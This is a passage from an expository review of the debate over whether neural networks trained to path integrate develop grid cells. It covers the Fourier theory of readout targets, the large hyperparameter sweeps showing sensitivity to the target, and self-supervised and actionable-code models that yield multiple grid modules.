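In 2019 experiments, Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network: a single layer like that of Dordek's team, a simple recurrent network, and an LSTM network modelled on DeepMind's. With broad Gaussian targets and no constraint on activity, all three developed square lattices. With a centre-surround target, they developed irregular maps that occasionally looked hexagonal. When the researchers also ruled out negative activity, all three developed regular hexagonal lattices.

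The square lattices depend on the geometry of the simulated floor. If the floor is a square of side L whose opposite edges join, a wave must complete a whole number of cycles along each side, so the available wavevectors form a square grid with spacing 2π/L. A broad Gaussian target has its power near zero frequency, where the only nonuniform waves available run parallel to the sides. Two of these waves crossing at right angles make a square lattice.

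This requires more than one unit, because the best map for a single unit is uniform. If the units' maps have to differ, one can be uniform and the rest have to use the next-best waves.

The same reasoning may explain the square lattices that Cueva and Wei found, but the theory does not strictly cover their networks. The networks' training targets, the x and y coordinates, grow steadily across the box, so the correlation between two places depends on where they are as well as on the displacement between them.

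A target with a narrow bump and surround has a larger ring, which passes close to many of the available points. Without a constraint on activity, training can produce any mixture of the corresponding waves, and most mixtures look irregular. A few happen to contain three waves at nearly 60°, which would account for the occasional hexagonal-looking map. DeepMind's target was a very sharp peak, and Sorscher and colleagues obtained similar irregular maps when they trained on it.

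### A worked example in two dimensions

At a distance r from an output unit's preferred spot, the difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) target is

p(r) = α_E exp(−r²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−r²/2σ_I²)

Here σ_E and σ_I are the widths of the central bump and the surround, and α_E and α_I are their amplitudes. Its Fourier transform in two dimensions is

p̂(k) = 2π [α_E σ_E² exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I² exp(−σ_I²k²/2)]

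Schaeffer and colleagues give the one-dimensional version, which multiplies the exponentials by σ_E and σ_I instead of σ_E² and σ_I². This changes which amplitudes produce a ring.

The difference-of-softmaxes (DoS) target divides each bump by the total over all output units, whose preferred spots are at c₁, c₂ and so on:

pᵢ(x) = exp(−|x − cᵢ|²/2σ_E²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − cⱼ|²/2σ_E²) − exp(−|x − cᵢ|²/2σ_I²) / Σⱼ exp(−|x − cⱼ|²/2σ_I²)

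The two targets are easy to confuse. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several papers described a DoG target with equal amplitudes but used DoS in their code. The numbers below were calculated from the formulas, not taken from the papers, using widths of 0.12 m and 0.24 m. These widths were among the best settings in that team's search for grid-like units.

Take equal amplitudes first. At the preferred spot the two Gaussians cancel exactly, and everywhere else the wider one is larger, so the target has no central bump at all. Apart from the factor 2π, its transform is

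0.0144 exp(−0.0072k²) − 0.0576 exp(−0.0288k²)

At zero frequency this equals −0.0432. It crosses zero near 8.0 radians per metre and reaches a small positive peak of 0.0043 near 11.3. The eigenvalue depends on the square of this quantity, so the uniform map, at zero frequency, has about 100 times the power of the peak near 11.3, and the theory predicts no lattice.

Normalising the bumps changes the result. If preferred spots cover the floor evenly, each total in the DoS formula is roughly constant away from the walls and proportional to the squared width. Doubling the width therefore makes the total four times as large. DoS is then close to a DoG target in which the central bump has four times the amplitude of the surround, and the transform is proportional to

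exp(−0.0072k²) − exp(−0.0288k²)

This is zero at zero frequency, because the bump and the surround now have equal volume. Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(0.0216k²) = 4, so k² = ln 4 / 0.0216 ≈ 64.2. The ring has a radius of about 8.0 radians per metre, or a wavelength of 0.78 m.

Three such waves make a hexagonal lattice whose spacing is 2/√3 times the wavelength, or about 0.91 m. This is 7.5 times the width of the central bump, the same ratio that Dordek and colleagues found in their simulations. The ratio depends on the form of the surround. At this spacing, a box 2.2 m wide holds fewer than two and a half repeats.

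Other amplitude ratios can work too. With these widths, the ring has more power than zero frequency once the bump-to-surround ratio exceeds about 2.8. At about 13.4, the ring becomes too small for even one full wave to fit across the box. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that usable ratios span less than a factor of ten.

The box also means that waves in different directions no longer all have equal power. If opposite edges join, the available wave closest to the ring runs diagonally, with two cycles along each wall. Two such waves, at right angles, together make a tilted square lattice. The closest available triangle to an equilateral one has angles of 53°, 63° and 63°, and its waves have on average about 3% less power. A penalty on negative activity must therefore be strong enough to outweigh this 3% difference, or the square lattice will remain, whereas on a perfect ring any penalty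 would be enough.

### Several units and several spacings

For many units, the maps become the columns of a matrix G, and the problem is to maximise the sum of gᵀCg over all the maps while keeping them orthonormal. That is, each map has the same overall size, and the product of any two maps, summed over the floor, is zero. The solution uses as many of the top eigenvectors as there are units. As the number of units grows, these eigenvectors fill the ring with the most power and then spread to rings with less.

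Sorscher and colleagues obtained hexagonal maps with several spacings this way. In a square box, the lowest available frequencies are in the proportions 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8, so some neighbouring spacings differ by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Rodent modules have a similar ratio, but the team doubted that these frequencies explain the modules, because the ratio in the maps comes from the arbitrary choice of a square box with joined edges. Dordek and colleagues also found two groups of spacings with a ratio near 1.4, but no third group.

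Schaeffer and colleagues argue that, for Gaussian targets, the theory predicts far too many spacings. The number of different lattices grows almost as fast as the number of units, so a network of 4,096 units could have hundreds, while a rodent has perhaps four to eight. The derivation for one unit also does not explain why cells in a real module share an orientation, since every rotation of the triangle on a perfect ring is equally good.

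### What the derivation assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues listed the derivation's assumptions. The most important for the wider dispute is that each unit's activity is already a function of position. An untrained recurrent network that receives only velocities does not meet this assumption, because two routes to the same spot can leave it in different states. It acquires stable maps of position by learning to path integrate. The theory therefore starts from a network that already tracks position, and describes which maps suit the readout.

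The derivation also assumes the readout weights are always optimal for the current maps, as if they adjusted much faster than the maps do. It uses squared error, whereas the path-integrating networks in the 2023 paper minimised cross-entropy. Sorscher and colleagues report that numerical simulations with cross-entropy gave similar results.

Orthonormality is harder to defend. Both papers argue that mixing the maps together and undoing the mixture in the readout weights leaves the output unchanged, so the maps may as well be orthonormal. This works if activity can take either sign. If activity must be non-negative, mixing can break that constraint. Two non-negative maps are also orthogonal only if they are never active in the same bin, but cells in a real module overlap heavily. The problem doesn't arise with a single unit, so the argument for hexagons is cleanest in that case.

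Translation invariance requires identical, evenly spread bumps. Real place cells don't meet this requirement, and later work used recordings to test how far they depart from it. Walls break the invariance even in a simulation, because no output units have preferred locations beyond them. Sorscher and colleagues argue that plane waves remain a good approximation inside a walled box.

The exact result holds only when the floor has no edges or its edges are joined, and the square lattices also require a small box. If the box shapes the lattice, changing the box should change the lattice's form and spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues object that real grid cells keep their pattern in familiar rooms of different sizes.

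### A theory of targets or of path integration

The encoding problem does not include velocity. The lattice follows from the correlations in P and the constraint on activity, both of which the programmer chooses. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore call the work "a theory of Fourier structure in supervised targets". Their best evidence is that the theory's own supporters trained single-layer networks without any velocity signal, and these networks developed the same maps as the recurrent ones.

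Sorscher and colleagues treat the same fact as the theory's main success. In their account, the architectures develop similar maps because each has to produce place-cell activity from its hidden units through one layer of weights, and this shared encoding problem determines the maps. They claim that a network that path integrates, has non-negative activity and must produce centre-surround outputs will tend to develop hexagonal maps. They don't claim that grid cells imply path integration, and they cite the model of Dordek's team as a counterexample.

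That answer makes the theory consistent, but it means that path integration does not help determine the lattice. Path integration could still affect how a network uses its lattice, and the 2019 paper acknowledged that the theory did not explain how trained networks keep their patterns stable or update them as the animal moves.

Sorscher and colleagues proposed a link to mechanism. The equation for learning a non-negative map is almost the same as the equation for activity in a continuous attractor network, with the target's correlation matrix C in place of the connections between neurons. A centre-surround target thus has the same role as the local excitation and wider inhibition that modellers build into attractor networks by hand. But in an attractor network the pattern forms across a sheet of neurons at one moment, while in the encoding problem it forms across the floor of a room. Schaeffer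 and colleagues note that an animal's sheet of neurons has a fixed size, but the rooms it visits vary in size.

The two sides also disagree about how well the theory predicts the results of training. *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022) argues that hexagonal grid cells emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and not otherwise. The derivation alone cannot settle this, because gradient descent may not reliably find the map that best solves the encoding problem when it trains a recurrent network.

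## How often path-integrating networks develop grid cells

The theory identifies the maps that best suit a readout target, but only experiments can show how often training produces them. In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed anything resembling a grid cell. Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022, and Schaeffer's group responded with new experiments in December 2023.

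### The 2022 sweep

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a hyperparameter sweep, keeping the simulated box and velocity inputs of the standard experiment and varying most of the other choices. They trained simple recurrent networks and three designs (LSTM, GRU and UGRNN) in which learned gates control what stays in memory. Each unit's output was either a plain weighted sum or that sum passed through ReLU, tanh or a sigmoid (which keeps it between zero and one). They also varied the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), testing three, as well as dropout, the starting weights, the penalty on large weights and the random seed.

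The readout targets were Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, and populations of output units with Gaussian, DoG or DoS bumps. The team varied the width of the bumps, the number of fields per output unit and the relative width of any surround. For DoG, they also varied the relative amplitudes of the bump and the surround.

Training every combination would have taken too much compute, so the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells. They also counted a network as having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored high enough. Both choices made grid cells easier to find, which strengthens the negative result.

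### Results by target

Whether grid-like units appeared depended mainly on the readout target:

| Readout target | Grid-like units in the 2022 sweep |
|---|---|
| Cartesian or polar coordinates | None |
| Gaussian | None, though some units scored high |
| DoG, equal amplitudes | None |
| DoG, adjusted amplitudes | One run in 1,086 did as well as DoS |
| DoS, same width for every output unit | Yes, at some widths and with some seeds |
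| DoS, varied widths and several fields per unit | None |

The first result, on training networks to output coordinates, applies to networks without noise or a penalty on activity, since Schaeffer and colleagues list neither among their settings. Cueva and Wei's networks needed both to develop square lattices when trained to output coordinates, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The high-scoring units in the Gaussian networks had triangular maps with no repeating pattern.

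### The published description and the code

Several papers described their training target as an equal-amplitude difference of Gaussians (DoG), but their code used a difference of softmaxes (DoS). To test whether this mattered, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ReLU networks on the target as described, over a range of widths, and found no grid cells. Anyone who had rebuilt the networks from the papers alone would therefore have failed to reproduce the main result.

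Sorscher and colleagues correct the description in their 2023 *Neuron* paper. In the methods section, they give the DoS formula and call it similar to a DoG with "slightly different normalization". The word "slightly" is misleading, because when the amplitudes are equal, the normalisation determines whether the target has a useful ring of frequencies.

Other DoG amplitudes do produce such a ring, and the theory predicts lattices when the ring is large enough for at least one full wave to fit in the box. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, as predicted, no network developed a lattice outside this range of amplitudes, but most networks within it still scored no better than filtered noise.

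They then searched the permitted range more densely, choosing amplitudes close to those that DoS produces. Of 1,086 runs, one did as well as the DoS networks, with a bump about 3.57 times as strong as the surround. Two other runs that differed from it only in the seed scored poorly.

This search used a stricter standard than the main sweep because a run's whole distribution of grid scores had to match that of the DoS networks. Its low success rate therefore cannot be compared with the others. Still, the search shows that training on a target with a suitable ring does not reliably produce a lattice.

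It is unclear why DoS works so much better. Away from the walls, a DoS target is nearly the same as a DoG target with an amplitude ratio of 4, close to 3.57. Near a wall, fewer preferred spots contribute to each total, so the DoS normalisation makes the bumps taller. This might help lattices form, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

### A single module

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for multiple modules by training networks on DoS targets of many widths, with three runs at each width. In almost every run, the grid spacings formed a single cluster. Schøyen's group independently reported the same result.

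The spacing also grew steadily with the width of the target. Since the programmer chooses that width, the networks do not predict how far apart a rodent's firing fields should be.

The team also used networks trained at different widths to represent different modules. The ratios between neighbouring grid spacings were closer to 1 than to the rodent value of about 1.4. This comparison is less informative than the others because the ratios depend partly on how closely the researchers spaced the widths.

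### Varied place fields

Schaeffer and colleagues varied the target's fields to make it more like real place cells. They started from the settings that had worked best, a ReLU network with bumps 12 cm wide and surrounds twice as wide. They then gave each output unit four fields on average, with widths drawn uniformly from 6 cm to 1 m and surrounds 1.25 to 4.5 times as wide. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but none developed grid cells.

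The team concluded that grid cells disappear when the target resembles real place cells. But the change also broadened the fields to an average width of 53 cm, more than four times the original, in a box 2.2 m across. If every field had been 53 cm wide with a surround twice as wide, the theory would predict a lattice spacing of about 4 m, which would not fit in the box.

The theory would still apply to fields scattered at random over the floor, because their correlations are also roughly translation-invariant. Such broad fields would shift most of the target's power to low frequencies, so the theory might have predicted this failure. A test with varied widths averaging 12 cm would separate the effect of varying the widths from the effect of making the fields broader.

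### The reply from Sorscher and colleagues

In their reply, Sorscher and colleagues claimed that grid cells appear reliably where their theory predicts them, not in every path-integrating network. On this view, a sweep that includes many unsuitable targets will produce many failures, and those failures support the theory. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Sorscher's group also replied that the theory already contained the 2022 results, and took the sweep as an accusation of "non-transparent fine-tuning".

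In the *Neuron* paper, Sorscher and colleagues found hexagonal maps in three architectures, and two further results give some evidence of robustness. ReLU networks had higher average grid scores than tanh networks at every strength tested of the penalty on large recurrent weights. Penalising negative activity during training worked as well as ruling it out with ReLU.

These results show that the lattice does not depend on one architecture or one exact form of the constraint. They provide less evidence about the target, which the 2022 sweep had identified as the critical choice. Sorscher's group claimed in their reply that DoS networks develop grid cells over a range of target widths and that Gaussian targets can also produce lattices. Others could check both claims, and the group released code to demonstrate the second.

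### Larger networks and a wider range of widths

The 2022 sweep varied the DoS width from 8 to 20 cm and found that modest changes could make grid cells disappear. The reply reported stable results, but only for widths from 11 to 13 cm. It also used networks with 4,096 recurrent units rather than the sweep's 1,024. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore repeated the wider sweep with 4,096 units. Grid cells again appeared at some widths and not at others, although every network tracked position well.

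The two results are compatible. Widths of 11 to 13 cm are within about 8% of the favoured 12 cm, so grid cells can be stable over that range and still disappear at widths further from 12 cm. The lattice spacing is about 7.5 times the width, as calculated earlier, so the narrow range covers spacings of roughly 0.8 to 1 m and the wide range covers 0.6 to 1.5 m.

Box size may explain some of the failures. A lattice with a spacing of 1.5 m repeats less than one and a half times across a 2.2 m box, so a grid score could hardly detect it. Box size doesn't explain failures at the narrow end of the range, where more than three repeats would fit.

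It is also somewhat unclear which width the original networks used. Sorscher and colleagues' published table of settings gives 20 cm for the centre and 40 cm for the surround, at the upper edge of the disputed range, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues treat 12 cm as the ideal width.

### Lattices from Gaussian targets

If Gaussian targets could produce lattices, the theory would depend less on an inhibitory surround that real place cells seem to lack. The code released with the reply did produce square lattices from a Gaussian target, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code used a different kind of network from the one in the group's main experiments. The network followed DeepMind's 2018 design, and the lattices appeared only in the layer after the recurrent LSTM units.

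The settings also differed. The *Neuron* paper lists the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,500 training batches for the square lattices, and RMSProp, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 10,000 batches for its main network. (The learning rate determines how far the weights move at each update.) The released code also used 50% dropout in the layer with the lattices.

Schaeffer and colleagues changed these settings one by one. With less dropout, a lower learning rate or a different optimiser, the lattice-like maps faded or disappeared. Good path integration did not require any of the special settings.

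The 2023 team also trained the simpler recurrent networks on Gaussian targets from 5 to 50 cm wide, in steps of 2.5 cm. As the team read the theory, tanh networks should have developed square lattices and ReLU networks hexagonal ones. But the tanh networks generally had lower square scores than filtered noise, and the ReLU networks generally had lower hexagonal scores than the noise. ReLU networks trained on 12 cm DoS targets did score above most of the noise, so the test could detect lattices.

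Sorscher's group showed that some networks with Gaussian targets develop square lattices, but not that the target and path integration are enough to produce them. The wider sweep is evidence that they aren't enough.

### Square and hexagonal lattices in one network

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the prediction that ruling out negative activity favours hexagonal lattices over square ones. They used the settings that had produced the best hexagonal grids, with three seeds each for tanh and ReLU. Switching to ReLU raised the hexagonal scores, as predicted, but raised the square scores even more. When they looked at the maps, they found both hexagonal and square lattices in the same networks. They had trained these networks 20 times as long as Sorscher's group, so the square lattices were probably not an early stage that longer training would remove.

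The theory can explain this only by also taking into account the shape of the box. The square lattice has a 3% advantage in the worked example, and the penalty on negative activity may overcome it for some units but not for others. Even then, the networks would differ from real rats in having square lattices.

### An earlier claim that grid cells are ubiquitous

Two years before the large sweep, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*. They reported grid-like maps in a network that estimated its position from single images, with no velocity signal and no memory. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, after arranging the images on a plane so that each had a position. Units in these networks were active in scattered spots, which the researchers said did not form a grid.

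Their experiments with training settings support a more limited conclusion. Using code from DeepMind's 2018 study, they compared learning rates of 0.001 and 0.00001. They also compared a strict limit (0.00001) with a loose one (1) for gradient clipping, which caps the size of the error signal used to update the weights. Of the four combinations, only the low learning rate with strict clipping produced hexagonal maps. Square maps began to appear at the higher rate and became widespread when clipping was also loose.

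Li, Deng and Wang then restricted the output units' preferred spots to part of the room, such as half or a quarter. The networks still reached a low training error, but the grid pattern disappeared. The authors acknowledged that "manual fine-tuning is still necessary" to obtain hexagonal maps. They trained the image-based network with the same low learning rate and strict clipping that had worked before.

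These results agree with the later experiments more than the title suggests. Li, Deng and Wang found that a high learning rate favours square maps in networks of DeepMind's type, and that accurate networks can lack any lattice, as did Schaeffer and colleagues. The 2020 study's hexagonal maps are also uncertain evidence of grid cells, because they came from a network like DeepMind's. The units in DeepMind's network scored no higher than filtered noise, and the 2020 study did not compare its own maps with such noise.

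### What a success rate measures

The share of networks that develop grid cells depends on which settings the researcher includes. Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks on each of five targets, and only one target produces grid cells, in 60% of its runs. The overall success rate is 600 out of 5,000, or 12%. Dropping the four unproductive targets would raise the rate to 60%, and adding five more unproductive targets to the original five would lower it to 6%, even though the networks trained on the productive target would behave the same way in each case.

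The claim that grid cells are rare describes the settings in the 2022 sweep, because there is no natural population of path-integrating networks to sample from. The same is true of high success rates, such as the 100 out of 100 that Banino and colleagues obtained by changing only the random seed.

The number of grid cells found also depends on the grid-score threshold. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports 58 grid cells among the model's recurrently driven units at a threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the count to 542, including some units with distorted fields near the walls. The model normally obeys Dale's law, under which each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. When the researchers removed this rule and kept the threshold at 0.3, the count fell from 58 to 3.

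Some conclusions from the 2022 sweep do not depend on the overall rate. One network that path integrates accurately without grid cells would show that the task does not require them, and Schaeffer and colleagues found thousands. Comparisons between targets are also informative regardless of how many networks the team trained on each. Runs that differed only in their seeds show that identical settings can produce different maps.

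### Whether fine-tuning is a problem

Sensitivity to settings does not by itself rule out a model of the brain. Dorrell and Whittington consider the need for fine-tuning interesting but "clearly not fatal", since the brain could use the settings that work. Evolution and development tune many biological quantities closely.

This answer still doesn't explain why the brain would have those particular settings. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the DoS target does not improve path integration. If that is also true in animals, selection for accurate path integration would not favour such a target, and an explanation for grid cells would have to include some other benefit.

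Dorrell and Whittington consider the target's difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) shape a bigger problem, since it fits hippocampal place cells less well than a Gaussian does. They acknowledge that the theory might make an interesting prediction about how place cells and grid cells are related, but they know of no evidence for it.

### Testing the target against recordings

In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) used existing recordings from animals to check two assumptions that the theory makes about place cells. The first is translation invariance.

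The team analyzed data from 320 recording sessions of calcium imaging, which detects active neurons by changes in fluorescence. For each session, they built a table of the correlations between positions. Under perfect translation invariance, all entries along any one diagonal are equal. They measured how far each table was from the closest one with that property. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from 15,000 artificial place cells with identical DoG bumps.

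The recorded populations departed from translation invariance differently from the artificial ones. The difference was statistically significant on one measure of the departure (p = 4.72 × 10⁻⁵) and on another that accounted for the overall size of the correlations (p = 1.44 × 10⁻⁸⁷).

These probabilities confirm that real place cells differ from the idealised ones, which nobody doubted, but they do not show whether the difference is large enough to prevent a lattice. Noise in the recordings would also contribute to the difference. The eigenvectors are more relevant because they determine the maps that the theory predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the leading eigenvectors of the recorded tables were not periodic, so the theory would not predict lattices from these populations.

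The second assumption is that each readout has a centre-surround shape. Place cells' firing does not show one, but Sorscher's group had suggested that the readout might be the input a place cell receives, including input too weak to make it fire. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore collected published recordings of the voltage inside place cells. They saw no inhibitory surround near the place fields, though they compared a small selection of cells by eye.

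A third possibility is that the readout represents only the input a place cell receives from grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no technique that could measure this input separately, so the centre-surround assumption could still be correct for it, but no direct evidence supports that yet.

### Disagreements of fact and of emphasis

Both sides agree that networks can path integrate without grid cells. They also agree that hexagonal lattices in these experiments depend on a suitable target and a constraint such as non-negative activity.

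They disagree about three matters of fact: how far the DoS width can change before grid cells disappear, whether Gaussian targets produce lattices without dropout and unusual training settings, and whether the theory's conditions are enough for training to produce a hexagonal lattice. On all three, the 2023 experiments support Schaeffer's group and cover a wider range of settings than the results they challenge.

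Much of the remaining dispute is about emphasis. The first highlight of the *Neuron* paper by Sorscher and colleagues reads: "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells." It doesn't mention the target, although a short summary on the same page describes centre-surround outputs as essential. Schaeffer and colleagues say they object to researchers choosing a target that produces grid cells and then presenting the result as a natural consequence of path integration. They say they never objected to tuning itself.

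That criticism of the presentation is fair, but path integration does contribute something. Dorrell and Whittington point out that a model that only has to encode position produces two groups of hexagonal maps, rotated by 30° from each other. When a recurrent network also has to path integrate, the maps share one orientation, as they do in a real module. In these experiments the lattice comes from the target, and path integration appears to align it across units.

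## Which added constraints produce grid cells

A readout target can build a lattice into a network. To find out what else can do this, some researchers dropped the target and wrote the qualities of a good position code directly into the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They then removed terms from the loss one at a time to see which of four grid-cell properties disappeared: the hexagonal lattice, the module of shifted copies, the set of modules with different spacings, and the partner population of conjunctive cells.

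### Preserving distances

A position code is a conformal isometry if a short step changes the activity by an amount that depends only on the step's length, and not on its direction or starting point:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖

Here g(x) lists the activity of every unit at position x, s is a constant, and the double bars mean the length of a vector.

Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Grid Cells Without Path Integration*, applied this idea to a model that only has to encode position. Dorrell and Whittington write its loss as

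loss = α E[w (‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)²] − (1 − α) E[Σᵢ gᵢ(x)], where w = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σₓ²)

E means an average over positions, and α sets the balance between the terms. No unit may have negative activity, and the squared activities at each position must sum to one.

The first term favors activity patterns whose distance from each other matches the distance on the floor, but only for places within about σₓ of each other. Dorrell and Whittington describe the second term as a penalty on activity, but the minus sign in their formula makes it a reward. The sum is largest when all units are equally active, so a reward would move the patterns for different places closer together.

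The model develops hexagonal maps with a single spacing. Dorrell and Whittington attribute this to the same filtering effect that a difference-of-Gaussians (DoG) target has. A wave much longer than σₓ hardly changes within the region that counts towards the loss, and a very short wave makes neighbouring places look too different. The loss therefore favours a ring of intermediate frequencies, and the ring's radius shrinks as σₓ grows. The programmer still chooses the lattice spacing, but now through σₓ instead of the width of a place field.

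Preserving distance also gives hexagonal grids a small advantage over square ones, because the change in activity depends less on the direction of the animal's step. Suppose each grid is a sum of plane waves with angular spatial frequency k, the units' phases cover the lattice evenly, and the animal takes a step of length 1/k. With two waves at right angles, the squared change in activity is about 4% larger for a diagonal step than for a step along either wave. With three waves at 60°, the squared change varies with direction by only about 0.04%.

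The hexagons appear when the second term of the loss uses the sum of the activities, but not when it uses the sum of their squares. Dorrell and Whittington call this difference an interesting mathematical puzzle. If σₓ is much larger than the box and there are many units, the best maps are place cells.

Like the encoding-only models described earlier, this model produces lattices in two orientations. Adding path integration aligns the lattices into one module. Dorrell and Whittington report that Xu and colleagues also obtained a single module, using a standard recurrent network with a conformal constraint and non-negative activity of fixed total size.

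### Actionable representations

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, started from path integration instead. They call a code actionable if each movement has its own matrix T that updates the activity correctly from every position:

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx) g(x)

The matrix for a step north, for instance, has to work wherever the animal is. Because movements combine like the elements of a mathematical group, this requirement restricts every unit's map to a constant plus a sum of plane waves. The waves of all N units in a population must also come from one shared set of fewer than N/2 frequencies.

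Many useless codes meet this condition, including one with the same activity everywhere. Dorrell and colleagues therefore chose the code that minimises

loss = ∬ exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²/2σ_g²) χ(x, x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′

The exponential is close to 1 when activity at two places is nearly the same, and falls towards 0 when it differs by much more than σ_g. The weight χ is small for places closer together than a chosen resolution, and p is how often the animal visits each place. Activity must be non-negative, and each unit's average squared activity is fixed.

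The team supports its argument for grid cells with simulations and partial derivations rather than a full proof. A single wave dips below zero, so a unit needs a constant offset to keep its activity non-negative. The offset uses up activity without distinguishing any places. Adding waves at multiples of the first frequency raises the troughs, so a smaller offset is enough, and the map becomes a lattice. Since the population has few frequencies to share, the units can all have such maps only if the maps are shifted copies of one another, which makes the units a module.

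The lattice is hexagonal because of χ and p. χ favours low frequencies because it allows nearby places to have similar representations, while p favours frequencies high enough for the response to vary within the area the animal visits. A hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into the band between these limits.

Several modules arise because two requirements on the frequencies conflict. Each unit needs frequencies in simple ratios to keep its map non-negative. But two waves whose frequencies are in a simple ratio, such as 3 to 2, often repeat together, so both fail to distinguish many of the same pairs of places. With several modules, the frequencies can be in simple ratios within each module but not between modules.

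Dorrell and colleagues removed each ingredient in turn, using a small floor with joined edges. When activity could be negative, the maps became irregular mixtures of waves. Without the loss, they had few frequencies and a large constant offset. Without the matrix condition, units had firing fields scattered at random, because nothing favored a regular arrangement. Making σ_g very large preserved the lattice but reduced the code to one module.

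### Linear and nonlinear measures

The effect of σ_g reflects a general difference between linear and nonlinear measures of how good a code is. A linear measure adds up the squared distances between activity patterns, so a given increase in squared distance raises the score equally whether the two patterns were identical or already far apart. With a nonlinear measure such as the exponential above, separating two patterns further adds little to the score once they are easy to tell apart.

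The earlier example of twelve positions on a line shows why this matters. Seven cells can form one module that repeats every seven steps, or two modules, one repeating every three steps and the other every four. They can also act as broad place cells, five of which cover two neighbouring positions each. The table compares these three codes and a code with twelve place cells over all 66 pairs of positions. Every pattern has length one, and the nonlinear score uses σ_g = 0.5.

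| Code | Pairs with identical activity | Linear score (higher is better) | Nonlinear score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven broad place cells | 5 | 122 | 6.1 |
| One module of seven cells | 5 | 122 | 6.1 |
| Modules of three and four cells | 0 | 102 | 4.7 |
| Twelve place cells | 0 | 132 | 1.2 |

Under the linear measure, the two seven-cell codes that confuse five pairs of positions score better than the two-module code, which confuses none. The two-module code scores worse because 30 pairs share one of their two active cells, which halves the squared distance between them. The nonlinear measure penalises that smaller distance only slightly and complete confusion much more. If σ_g rises to 2, the exponential becomes almost linear over these distances and the single module again scores better, 52.5 to 54.5.

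Path integration distinguishes between codes that these measures can't separate. The broad place cells tie with the single module, and they would score higher on the linear measure if confusing neighbouring positions counted as even a slightly smaller error than confusing distant ones. But the active cell and a step east always determine the next active cell in the single module, which isn't true when a place cell covers two positions.

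Other codes also match the two-module code's nonlinear score. Any code that assigns twelve different pairs of cells to positions, in any order, gets the same score if it uses each cell three or four times. Most such codes lack the simple updates that modules allow.

### Several modules in a trained network

The actionable model optimises the maps directly, without training a recurrent network. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, the same group that had criticised hand-designed targets, published *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), in which they trained a network with no readout.

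Velocity controls the network's recurrent weights. A small additional network turns each velocity into a full weight matrix W(vₜ), and the activity follows

gₜ = Norm(ReLU(W(vₜ) gₜ₋₁))

Norm rescales the activity to a vector of length one. For each training batch, a program draws a sequence of velocities and shuffles it many times. The resulting walks have the same start and end points but take different routes, so they cross often.

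The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

| Term | Formula | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Σ exp(−‖g − g′‖²/2σ_g²), for places more than σₓ apart | Different activity at different places |
| Invariance | Σ ‖g − g′‖², for places less than σₓ apart | The same activity by any route |
| Capacity | −‖average of g‖² | Using little of the available activity space |
| Conformal isometry | Variance of ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖/‖vₜ‖, for short steps | Equal change for equal steps in any direction |

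The capacity term pulls all the patterns together, opposing the separation term. If the code uses little of the available space for the places seen in training, it has room for other places.

Most units developed periodic maps, in three modules. Training walks stayed within 1.2 m of the start, yet the maps kept their spacing when the researchers tested the network in boxes up to 4 m wide. Schaeffer and colleagues varied five important settings by a factor of roughly three and found several modules throughout. They lacked the computing power for a wider sweep, so they had much less evidence that this result was robust than they had collected against the earlier models in their 2022 study.

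Removing the capacity term left a single module. In that network, 128 units shared a spacing and orientation, their phases covered the lattice evenly, and their joint activity lay on a torus. Reducing σ_g produced maps like those of place cells. Removing the separation term, the invariance term or the shuffling eliminated the units' spatial tuning.

These results show that a network can develop grid cells without place-cell targets. They do not isolate the cause of each property as well as the actionable model does. Schaeffer and colleagues left open what controls the number of modules, the ratios between their spacings, and whether the lattices are square or hexagonal. Training still uses information about position, because computing the loss requires the distance between any two points on the walks.

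### The 2026 synthesis

In their review, Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an accurate, path-integrable and biologically constrained code for position. They call a code accurate if a nonlinear decoder could recover position precisely from it. The biological constraints are mainly non-negative activity and a limit on how much activity or how many neurons the code can use.

They tested this account by optimising non-negative codes of fixed length under four objectives. When units were scarce, the best codes were:

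| Measure of accuracy | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

On this account, cells with scattered fields would encode position more efficiently than grid cells if the animal never had to update its position estimate from its own movement (path integration). The grid cells in a module are shifted copies of one another with the same spacing, so places one grid period apart produce the same activity across the whole module. Dorrell and Whittington therefore treat these shifted copies as the clearest sign that grid cells serve path integration.

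When there were more units than positions to distinguish, place cells performed best under all four objectives. The twelve-cell code in the table above shows that once every position can have its own cell, sharing cells between positions makes them harder to tell apart. The explanation for grid cells therefore works only if neurons are scarce relative to the places an animal must distinguish. This is plausible, since a rat has only tens of thousands of grid cells, but the optimisations assume scarcity and do not test it.

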